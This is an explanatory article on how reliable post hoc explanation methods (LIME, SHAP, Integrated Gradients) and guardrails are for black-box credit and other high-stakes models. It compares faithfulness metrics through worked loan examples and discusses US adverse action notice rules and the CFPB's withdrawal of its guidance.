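# The reliability of model explanations and guardrails for high-stakes black-box predictions

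## What are black-box predictions, explanations and guardrails?

Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use statistical models to estimate how likely it is that a borrower will stop repaying, a shadow on a scan is a tumour, or a defendant will offend again. A machine-learning model bases such estimates on past cases instead of rules a person wrote, and many of these models are too complex for anyone to trace how an input leads to an output. People use two kinds of protection with them. Explanations give an account of why a model produced a particular output, while guardrails limit what the model may output or stop people from using an output. An explanation can be convincing but false, and a guardrail can miss cases it is meant to catch, without anyone noticing.

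Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default (fail to repay). The model's inputs, called features, are the applicant's income, credit utilisation (the share of available credit already in use), length of credit history, and number of past delinquencies (missed or late payments). A loan officer enters these four numbers, and the model returns the estimated probability. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 15%.

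The model is a black box to the loan officer, who can see its outputs but not its reasoning. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because it is proprietary. The bank's model could well be both if a vendor sells it and keeps its workings secret. Publishing the code would then end the secrecy, but the model would still be too complicated to understand.

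A loan refusal is also a high-stakes decision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes high-stakes decisions by how much harm a single mistake can do. Machine learning developed through work on handwriting recognition and online advertising, where an error does little harm, but in a high-stakes decision even one false positive or false negative could be too many. The distinction is rough, and a small consumer loan is a borderline case, but a mortgage or a cancer diagnosis is clearly high-stakes.

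A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced afterwards by a separate method. Often the method only needs to query the model on chosen inputs and requires no knowledge of its internals, according to *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). US lenders have a legal reason to want such explanations, because they must state the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read both the regulation and its purpose as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. This property is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation is true of the model's behaviour.

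Guardrails come in three main kinds. A constraint is a property that the model must have for every input in a stated range, such as never raising the estimated risk when income rises and all else stays equal. A reject option is a rule that makes the model withhold its output when a case lies outside what it was built for or when its confidence is too low. The bank then typically passes the file to a person. An output filter checks a finished output and blocks it if it breaks a rule, such as a draft refusal letter that mentions the applicant's health. Unlike an explanation, which is a claim about the model that can be true or false, a guardrail is a restriction that can hold or fail, and using one doesn't require anyone to know why the model produced its output.

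### LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Most research on reliability concerns feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. In credit scoring, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) names LIME and SHAP as the post hoc methods researchers study most. Another attribution method, Integrated Gradients, comes from work on neural networks. All three methods examine how the model behaves on inputs other than the applicant's real file. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input, such as a different utilisation figure in a copy of the file. A baseline is a reference input, such as a typical applicant's file, against which a method measures contributions.

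Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The method generates some thousands of perturbed copies of the input, obtains the black box's output on each, gives more weight to the copies that lie close to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. In symbols, the explanation of input $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

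Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models (usually linear ones), $z$ is a perturbed copy of the original $x$, and $z'$ is a binary string recording which parts of the original remain in the copy. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between copy and original grows, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions, and the last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity, in practice by capping how many of them are non-zero.

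LIME therefore describes the model only near one applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is highly nonlinear even in that neighbourhood, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The copies are also random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a central defect of the method.

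SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Start with every feature absent, add them one at a time, and note how much the output moves when each arrives. Since the movement depends on what is already there, repeat this for every possible order and average. For feature $i$ out of a set $N$,

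$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is just the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a model with two features estimates the probability of default, in per cent, as $f(u,d) = 2 + 10u + 4d + 10ud$, where $u$ is utilisation as a fraction and $d$ is the number of delinquencies. The last term makes high utilisation worse for people who have already missed payments. The applicant has $u = 0.8$ and $d = 2$, so the model's output is 34% and the bank refuses the application. The baseline is a typical applicant with $u = 0.3$ and $d = 0$, whose estimate is 5%. An absent feature takes its baseline value, so the estimate is 10% with only the applicant's utilisation and 19% with only the applicant's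 delinquencies.

| Order of adding features | Effect of utilisation (points) | Effect of delinquencies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 10 − 5 = 5 | 34 − 10 = 24 |
| Delinquencies first | 34 − 19 = 15 | 19 − 5 = 14 |
| Average (SHAP) | 10 | 19 |

The two attributions add up to 29, exactly the gap between 34% and 5%. Delinquencies are the main reason for the refusal.

The principal reason can change with the baseline, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If the baseline is a borderline applicant with the same 30% utilisation as the first baseline, but one delinquency and an estimate of 12%, the intermediate outputs become 22% and 19%. Utilisation then gets 12.5 points and delinquencies get 9.5, so utilisation becomes the principal reason. No baseline is neutral. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a baseline of all zeros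 can produce odd results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary, while a baseline of averages gives zero credit to any feature on which the applicant is average.

Some versions of SHAP replace the single baseline with an average. One fills in absent features with values from many background applicants and averages the model's outputs. The conditional version averages only over applicants who share the values of the features that are present. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the conditional way but approximate it by treating features as independent, which gives the first version again. They also prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties, but this uniqueness holds only after someone defines what "absent" means.

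In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features, because they carry information about the three the model used, whereas the single-baseline version gave them zero. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the conditional version as standard. That version looks like the wrong choice for a refusal letter, because a bank could name income as a reason when its model ignores income. The US bank's procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examine ranks reasons by the single-baseline version.

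Four features have only 24 possible orders, but the number grows so quickly as features are added that software has to approximate. The best-known approximation, Kernel SHAP, is closely related to LIME. Slack and colleagues write both as the same weighted regression and find that they differ mainly in the weights, which LIME sets by a rule of thumb about distance and Kernel SHAP takes from game theory. In Kernel SHAP, with the bank's four features, a copy that keeps one or three of the applicant's values gets twice the weight of a copy that keeps two.

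Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly. The gradient at the applicant's own file can mislead. If risk rises with utilisation up to 70% and is flat after that, the gradient at 80% is zero, although high utilisation did raise the estimate. So the method walks in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and accumulates gradients on the way:

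$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral's value.

On the two-feature model, with the typical applicant as baseline, delinquencies average 1 along the path, so the slope in utilisation averages $10 + 10 \times 1 = 20$. Multiplying this by the change of 0.5 gives utilisation 10 points, and delinquencies get the remaining 19. SHAP gives the same split, but the agreement depends on this particular formula. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while SHAP divides it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results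 "somewhat subjective". Integrated Gradients also needs a model with gradients, so it can't be used on ensembles of decision trees.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, unlike LIME, satisfy completeness, which means that their attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that this definition needs the baseline. For example, a model that outputs 5% for everybody depends on no feature, so every attribution should be zero, but then the attributions would not sum to 5%. Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it does not guarantee insight. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) derives its negative results for methods that are both complete and linear (linear means, roughly, that without interactions a feature gets the same credit as it would on its own).

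### A right prediction, a true explanation, a good decision

People who ask whether such a system is reliable often treat three questions as one: whether the prediction is right, whether the explanation is true of the model, and whether the decision somebody makes using both is good. Phillips and colleagues explicitly separate the first two. Decision accuracy refers to the correctness of the system's judgment. Whether that judgment is right or wrong, the explanation may or may not describe how the system reached it.

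Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that would have been a mistake to use, even though its predictions were mostly right and the explanation of them was apparently true. They trained it to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christianity newsgroup, and it was right on 94% of held-out test posts. LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading features did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

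An odd-looking explanation can mean that the model relies on something odd or that the attribution method has gone wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of reliably told the two apart. In the newsgroup case, the counts and the web pages matter as much as the attribution because they are independent evidence that the model was at fault.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions and still be false. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because both features correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. Anyone who read that rule as an explanation of the first model would wrongly conclude that it uses race. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to need no separate explanation.

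Whether explanations lead to good decisions depends on the people using them, though a true explanation can help. Ribeiro and colleagues built an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten of the students trusted the model before seeing explanations of its predictions, and three did afterward. But the model was bad by design, so more suspicion was always the right response, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the explanations improved the students' judgment or just made them warier in general.

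In the bank example, the third answer can be no even when the other two are yes. Suppose the bank uses the borderline baseline, and its letter lists utilisation first. The applicant pays the cards down from 80% to 30% and applies again. The model's estimate is now 19%, and the bank refuses again. Both estimates may be right, and the attribution was exact for the comparison with the baseline, but the baseline applicant had one delinquency and this applicant still has two.

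## How is it measured whether an explanation is true of the model?

Anyone with permission to query a model can check whether an explanation is true of it, but an applicant who receives only a bank's list of reasons for a refusal can't. The usual check is to change the input and compare how the output changes with what the explanation implies. Researchers have proposed many versions of this check, and two of them can give opposite results for the same explanation, even when the model is a one-line formula that everyone can see.

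These checks are meant to measure faithfulness, which people often confuse with plausibility and stability. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds an explanation. Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or slightly changes the input.

A plausible explanation can be unfaithful because people judge plausibility by what they know about the world, and they may know nothing about the model. A loan officer knows that people on low incomes default more often, so "income" sounds right as a reason for almost any refusal, but it is always false if the bank's model ignores income. An implausible explanation can also be faithful. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) examined models that process scanned documents and found that words such as "Tobacco" and "Cigarette" were among the most important for several document types unrelated to smoking.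 The documents came from the tobacco industry, so the model may well have learned those words as a shortcut.

Stability is easy to measure by comparing the explanations for a few slightly altered copies of an input, but it doesn't show that an explanation is true of the model. A method that gave every applicant the same list of reasons would be perfectly stable and mostly wrong. Instability isn't always a defect either. If a model's estimate jumps when utilisation passes 70%, applicants at 69% and 71% should get different explanations. Of the 13 explanation methods that Saifullah and colleagues compared, the most stable was attention rollout, which traces how much each part of the input draws on the others through the layers of a network, but it was not among the best four for faithfulness.

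### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

All three of these metrics need a score $s$ that rises with the model's support for the output in question. For a refused applicant it could be the estimated probability of default. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies to attributions. The evaluator draws a perturbation $I$ from some chosen distribution, subtracts it from the input $x$, and compares the change in the score with the change that the attribution vector $\phi$ predicts:

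$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

A lower average is better, and zero means the attributions predicted every change exactly. In practice, the evaluator estimates the average from a sample of perturbations, so the result has sampling error.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a rationale, which is a set of features $R$ that an explanation singles out as important without giving them numbers. An evaluator can turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping its few highest-ranked features. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed both metrics in 2020 for models that classify text. Write $x^{R}$ for the input with only the features in $R$ kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with those features removed. Then

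$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency measures how much the model's probability for its original prediction drops when it is given only the rationale, the part of the input offered as the explanation. A smaller drop is better because it means the rationale is nearly enough to produce the prediction by itself. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the rationale is removed from the input, and here a larger drop is better because it suggests that the prediction depended on the rationale.

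Delinquencies are the better one-feature explanation on both metrics for the two-feature loan model from earlier, with the typical applicant as baseline. Removing delinquencies lowers the estimate from 34% to 10%, a drop of 24 points, while removing utilisation lowers it by only 15. Keeping only delinquencies lowers the estimate by 15 points, and keeping only utilisation lowers it by 24. The two metrics always agree when a model has two features, because removing one feature is the same as keeping only the other.

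With three features the metrics can come apart. Take a model whose score is

$$s = 0.6\,\max(A, B) + 0.3\,C$$

and an input on which $A$, $B$ and $C$ all equal 1, so that the score is 0.9. Removing a feature sets it to 0. Here $A$ and $B$ are substitutes, since either one is enough to earn the full 0.6.

| Explanation | Score after removing it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only it kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
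|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {C} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

{A} has zero comprehensiveness because $B$ fully compensates when $A$ is removed, so {C} is the better explanation by that measure. {A} is better by sufficiency, because $A$ alone preserves two thirds of the model's score. The two measures also select different explanations when two features are allowed. The best pair for comprehensiveness is {A, B}, because removing it lowers the score by 0.6, and the best pairs for sufficiency are {A, C} and {B, C}, either of which preserves the whole score.

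Infidelity has the same problem within a single metric, because the evaluator has to choose which perturbations to draw, and equally valid choices can rank the same attributions differently. Suppose SHAP gives each of the three features 0.3 on this input, and another attribution gives 0 to $A$, 0 to $B$ and 0.3 to $C$. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the second attribution predicts every change perfectly and has an infidelity of 0, while SHAP has 0.06. If the evaluator removes every possible group of features equally often, SHAP has the lower infidelity, about 0.05 compared with 0.10, because the second attribution has a large error whenever $A$ and $B$ are removed together.

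In *Navigating Disagreement*, Shanklin and colleagues construct a more general case, which tests whether such reversals need an artificial formula with substitutes. It has four features and a score that never falls when a feature is added. The full input scores 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions on all three metrics, turning each into a rationale by keeping its top two features.

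| Attribution to features 1–4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The one that scores best on infidelity ranks last on the other two metrics, although it gives the exact effect of removing any single feature. An input containing only its top two features scores 1 out of 20, because those features do very little without the rest.

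A developer could therefore make an explanation method look better by choosing the metric, and an auditor using a different metric could reject the same method in good faith. Shanklin and colleagues quote one group of researchers who concluded that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also quote another group that doubts faithfulness is a sensible goal for models that work on graphs.

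### What an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues give a less pessimistic account, in which a statement can be judged accurate or inaccurate only once it is clear what it means. The explanation {A} doesn't make that clear. It is false if it means that the score depends on $A$, because the score stays at 0.9 without $A$, but true if it means that $A$ is enough to produce most of the score. Comprehensiveness tests the first reading and sufficiency tests the second. An attribution is just as ambiguous, since a reader can take it as a prediction of how much the score will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of a few of them.

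To make the choices explicit, they write every metric in one form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $\nu$ is a distribution over comparisons, each between the original input and an altered one. The assessment rule $\ell$ determines which model responses count in favour of the explanation. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. They reconstruct eight published metrics in this form, and require each reconstruction to rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. Seven of the eight are enough to show the range.

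| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Perturbations from a chosen distribution | Small squared error in the predicted change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, replaced by a baseline | Larger drops where the attributions sum to more | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The rationale removed | A large drop in the score | One comparison |
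| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | The top-ranked features perturbed, a few more at each step | A large drop in the score | Mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to everything outside the top-ranked features | Little change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | A score that stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | The top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image, step by step | A score that recovers early | Mean over the steps |

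Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same assessment rule and differ only in their altered inputs. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use opposite rules, since a drop in the score counts in favor of the explanation under comprehensiveness and against it under sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness metrics differ mostly because they define different quantities, rather than because some measure less accurately. Although the metrics share a standard of accuracy, the model's own response to altered inputs, more careful measurement won't make those quantities converge. In the same way, better tapes won't reconcile two surveyors if one measures the distance between two towns by road and the other in a straight line. The choice of metric should therefore depend on how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a faithfulness score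 also report the three choices behind it and the reasons for them.

I expect most auditors to find this persuasive for the eight metrics, but part of the conclusion comes from how Shanklin and colleagues set up the problem.

The general form that Shanklin and colleagues give includes only metrics based on the model's scores, so all of these metrics share the same standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation disagrees about what faithfulness means, and no choice of comparisons will satisfy them. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge this view and limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

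### How the metrics behave on real models

The examples so far prove that metrics can disagree, but not how often they do. Saifullah and colleagues provide some evidence from four neural networks that classify scanned pages, label the entries on forms and receipts, and answer questions about a page. Across eight datasets, the researchers applied 13 explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and scored the results with 17 metrics, nine of them for faithfulness. They measured how closely each pair of metrics agreed in ranking the methods using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

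Five of the nine faithfulness metrics, including AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, correlated strongly with each other. A sixth, Sensitivity-N, correlated moderately with these, at around 0.5 to 0.65. A seventh correlated only weakly with one other metric. The last two, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest.

Saifullah and colleagues judged both monotonicity and infidelity unreliable in this setting. Monotonicity is 1 if the model's score moves steadily in one direction as the evaluator alters features in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. Even a tiny reversal produces a 0, so nearly every explanation got a 0. Infidelity gave almost the same value to every method except the two based on attention. These are failures of measurement rather than differences in what the explanations claim. However, the infidelity result covers only the version they tested,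 which adds random noise to the input, and the formula permits many other perturbations.

The strong correlation between AOPC and sufficiency is compatible with the three-feature example, in which removing features and keeping them led to opposite rankings. Saifullah and colleagues compared the rankings of whole methods, after averaging each method's scores over a dataset. One method can be better than another on average by both metrics even if the metrics disagree about many individual explanations. The average is the relevant figure for someone choosing software, but a refused applicant receives one explanation, and the correlations give little assurance about it.

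Metrics can also agree because they share a source of error. All the metrics that replace features used the same replacement values as the explanation methods, so if those values are bad, these metrics will all be wrong together. Occlusion was the most faithful method overall. It slides a window across the document, replaces what is inside it, and records how the output changes. The metrics work in a very similar way, which may explain some of occlusion's lead. Many of the differences between methods were too small to be statistically significant, and Saifullah and colleagues advise testing on several datasets and models before preferring one method to another.

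The three methods that did best across all the criteria also disagreed about what the models relied on. For one set of scanned pages, the researchers took the most important 10% of features in each explanation and counted how many came from the image and how many from the text. According to raw attention, up to 80% came from the image. Occlusion results were similar, with somewhat more weight on text and layout. According to Integrated Gradients, the model relied mainly on the text. An auditor who wanted to know whether the model used the words or the look of the page would therefore get opposite answers from different methods. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024). Saifullah and colleagues recommend relying on the method with the best record for faithfulness. This is reasonable, but the choice of explanation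 then depends on the choice of metric.

### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

Nearly all these metrics remove features, and a removed feature has to be replaced with some value. Suppose an evaluator tests the bank's model by setting the length of an applicant's credit history to zero and leaving the two missed payments in the file. Nobody can miss payments without a credit history, so the training data contained no such file, and the model's estimate for it could be almost anything. If the estimate changes a lot, the evaluator can't tell whether the length of the history mattered to the original decision or whether the model behaves erratically on impossible files. The same objection applies to LIME and SHAP, which also rely on artificial inputs.

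Saifullah and colleagues try to limit the problem by choosing replacement values carefully. For each kind of input (text, position, layout and image), they list several candidates, such as a blank, an average image or random noise. They replace 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features at random, repeat this three times, and measure how far the model's performance falls. Then they pick the candidate with the smallest average fall. They reason that every candidate removes information, so an unusually large fall probably comes from the strangeness of the altered input. For one network, the best replacement for words was the placeholder that stands for a hidden word, and the best for the image was an average image.

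The procedure takes little compute and makes the choice of replacement values less arbitrary, but a small fall in performance could also mean that the candidate leaves some of the information in place. An average of many scanned pages, for example, still looks like a page. If so, the test would understate how much the model depends on the image. The procedure also selects values that work well on average, so a particular altered file can still be impossible.

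Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2019. They remove the supposedly important features from the training data as well, retrain the model, and measure how much worse it gets. Inputs with missing features then resemble the data the model was trained on. But the retrained model is not the one that made the decision, and it may have learned to use a substitute, as a model trained without $A$ would learn to use $B$. The test is useful for comparing explanation methods in research, but it can't establish why the bank's existing model refused a particular person. Shanklin and colleagues leave it out of their framework because it changes the model instead of only the input.

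### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law shows how the purpose of an explanation can settle some of these choices. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant a statement of reasons, known as an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action", so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

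The official interpretation of the regulation says that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and that the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The interpretation therefore rules out replacing such a reason with a more convincing one, which would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

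However, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to CustomsMobile's copy of Regulation B's appendix, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. Such a notice is a rationale, since it names factors without giving them numbers. Infidelity is poorly suited to judging it, because infidelity tests predictions about the size of changes, and the notice contains none.

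The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, once applied these rules explicitly to black-box models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A note to the circular added that post hoc explanations only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for some models. A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), covered the proper use of the sample forms when lenders rely on artificial intelligence or complex credit models.

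On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The CFPB didn't criticize either circular specifically. It gave general reasons, chiefly that it now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". Guidance doesn't bind lenders in the way a statute or regulation does, so they must still give accurate reasons. But the withdrawal removed the regulator's explicit statement that a post hoc explanation needs validation, and so removed some of the pressure on lenders to validate.

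In 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants, and special purpose credit programmes, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. The CFPB published the new rule on 22 April, and it took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the rule removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule keeps the duty to give reasons and the ban on disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex.

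The distinction matters because the notices have two purposes. One is to discourage discrimination, since lenders who must state their reasons are less likely to act on reasons they would be ashamed of. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, this deterrent works mainly against disparate treatment, so the 2026 rule doesn't remove the argument for faithful notices. The other is to show applicants where they fell short, so they can improve their position or correct an error in their file.

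### Choosing the reasons with Shapley values

In 2022, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons for a refusal, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure first groups related features into factors that an applicant could understand, such as combining several measures of credit history into one factor. It then compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile, using the single-baseline version of SHAP to divide the difference in score among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of default. The notice lists the factors with the largest contributions.

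The researchers presented this as a way to generate explanations, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it also contains an implicit faithfulness metric. Let $N$ be a notice that names $k$ factors, and let $D$ be a random group of factors whose values the evaluator replaces with those of the reference profile. With the groups drawn according to the weights that Kernel SHAP uses, the notice that the procedure selects is the one that maximises

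$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right)$$

The first quantity is how much the score falls when the group is replaced, and the second is the share of the notice's reasons that the group contains. A notice does well if the score tends to fall more when more of its reasons are replaced. This procedure is related to faithfulness correlation, and each of its choices needs a justification.

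The choice of reference profile is the easier one to justify. The Wells Fargo researchers allow several profiles, but their illustration uses one at a favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the cut-off, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application it could have approved. The official interpretation gives this some support. It doesn't require any particular method, but one of its two examples compares the applicant with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score. The notice's educational purpose also supports a profile near the cut-off, since an applicant needs to know how to qualify, which doesn't require resembling the bank's best customers. In the earlier loan example, this would favour the borderline baseline, which made utilisation the principal reason, over the typical applicant, which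 made delinquencies the principal reason. However, the interpretation's other example uses the average among all applicants, so a lender could cite it to support that baseline instead.

Interactions between factors are harder to explain. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant with a short credit history and high utilisation, which together raise the log-odds of default by 4 but have no effect separately. Delinquencies independently raise the log-odds by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. SHAP splits the joint effect equally, so history and utilisation get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons names delinquencies and inquiries. But bringing either history or utilisation to the reference level would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the utilisation figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no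 reason to check it.

The metrics from the start of the section favour different notices here. Replacing delinquencies and inquiries together lowers the log-odds by 5.5, whereas replacing delinquencies and utilisation lowers them by 7, so comprehensiveness favours a notice that includes utilisation. Sufficiency favours the notice that SHAP selects. Keeping only delinquencies and inquiries at the applicant's values preserves 5.5 of the total 9.5, whereas keeping only delinquencies and utilisation preserves 3, because high utilisation has no effect without a short history. If the notice is supposed to help the applicant find the change that matters most, comprehensiveness looks like the better test, though an impossibility theorem limits how far attributions such as SHAP can be used to answer questions of that kind. If the notice is supposed to divide responsibility for the refusal without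 counting any effect twice, there is a good case for the SHAP ranking. The regulation requires the principal reasons but doesn't specify which of these purposes the notice should serve.

Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would not solve the problem in general. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking counts neither factor as important, as happened with $A$ and $B$ in the three-feature formula. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule. A lender could score whole notices by comprehensiveness, which identifies both factors in such a pair as long as the notice has room for them. But in the credit example, a notice listing delinquencies and history scores exactly the same as one listing delinquencies and utilisation, and either notice would omit a factor whose correction would have lowered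 the log-odds by 4. Since the notice must include every principal reason, the lender arguably has to list all three factors.

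## How certain is an explanation, and can it be certified?

Even after a lender has chosen a reference profile and a rule for picking reasons, it can get different lists of reasons for the same refusal. The list may change if the lender reruns the explanation software or retrains its model, or if a figure in the applicant's file changes slightly. Researchers can estimate each kind of variation. For some explanations they can also offer a guarantee, though it often covers less than it seems to.

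Random sampling is the simplest cause of uncertainty to deal with. When two runs of LIME or Kernel SHAP on the same applicant disagree, the difference is sampling error, which more queries reduce. Some explanations have no sampling error. With four features, for example, the bank can compute single-baseline SHAP exactly from 16 model outputs.

If an explanation changes when the input changes, the difference is harder to interpret, because the model may really treat the two files differently. After retraining, the explanation describes a different model. An adverse action notice has to describe the model used to refuse the applicant, so the notice isn't wrong just because next month's model would produce other reasons. But an analyst who uses explanations to learn why borrowers default should worry if the explanations of two equally accurate models suggest different causes.

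### Credible intervals for LIME and SHAP

Slack and colleagues estimate the sampling error with BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP. Both methods explain one input to one fixed model, so their intervals don't cover changes to the input or retraining.

They start from the linear model that LIME fits to the perturbed copies and add an error term:

$$f(z) = \phi^\top z' + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{\tau^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

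As before, the binary string $z'$ records which features the copy $z$ keeps, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight. The vector $\phi$ contains the attributions, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the output that the linear explanation does not account for. Dividing the error variance $\tau^2$ by the weight allows larger errors on copies far from the original.

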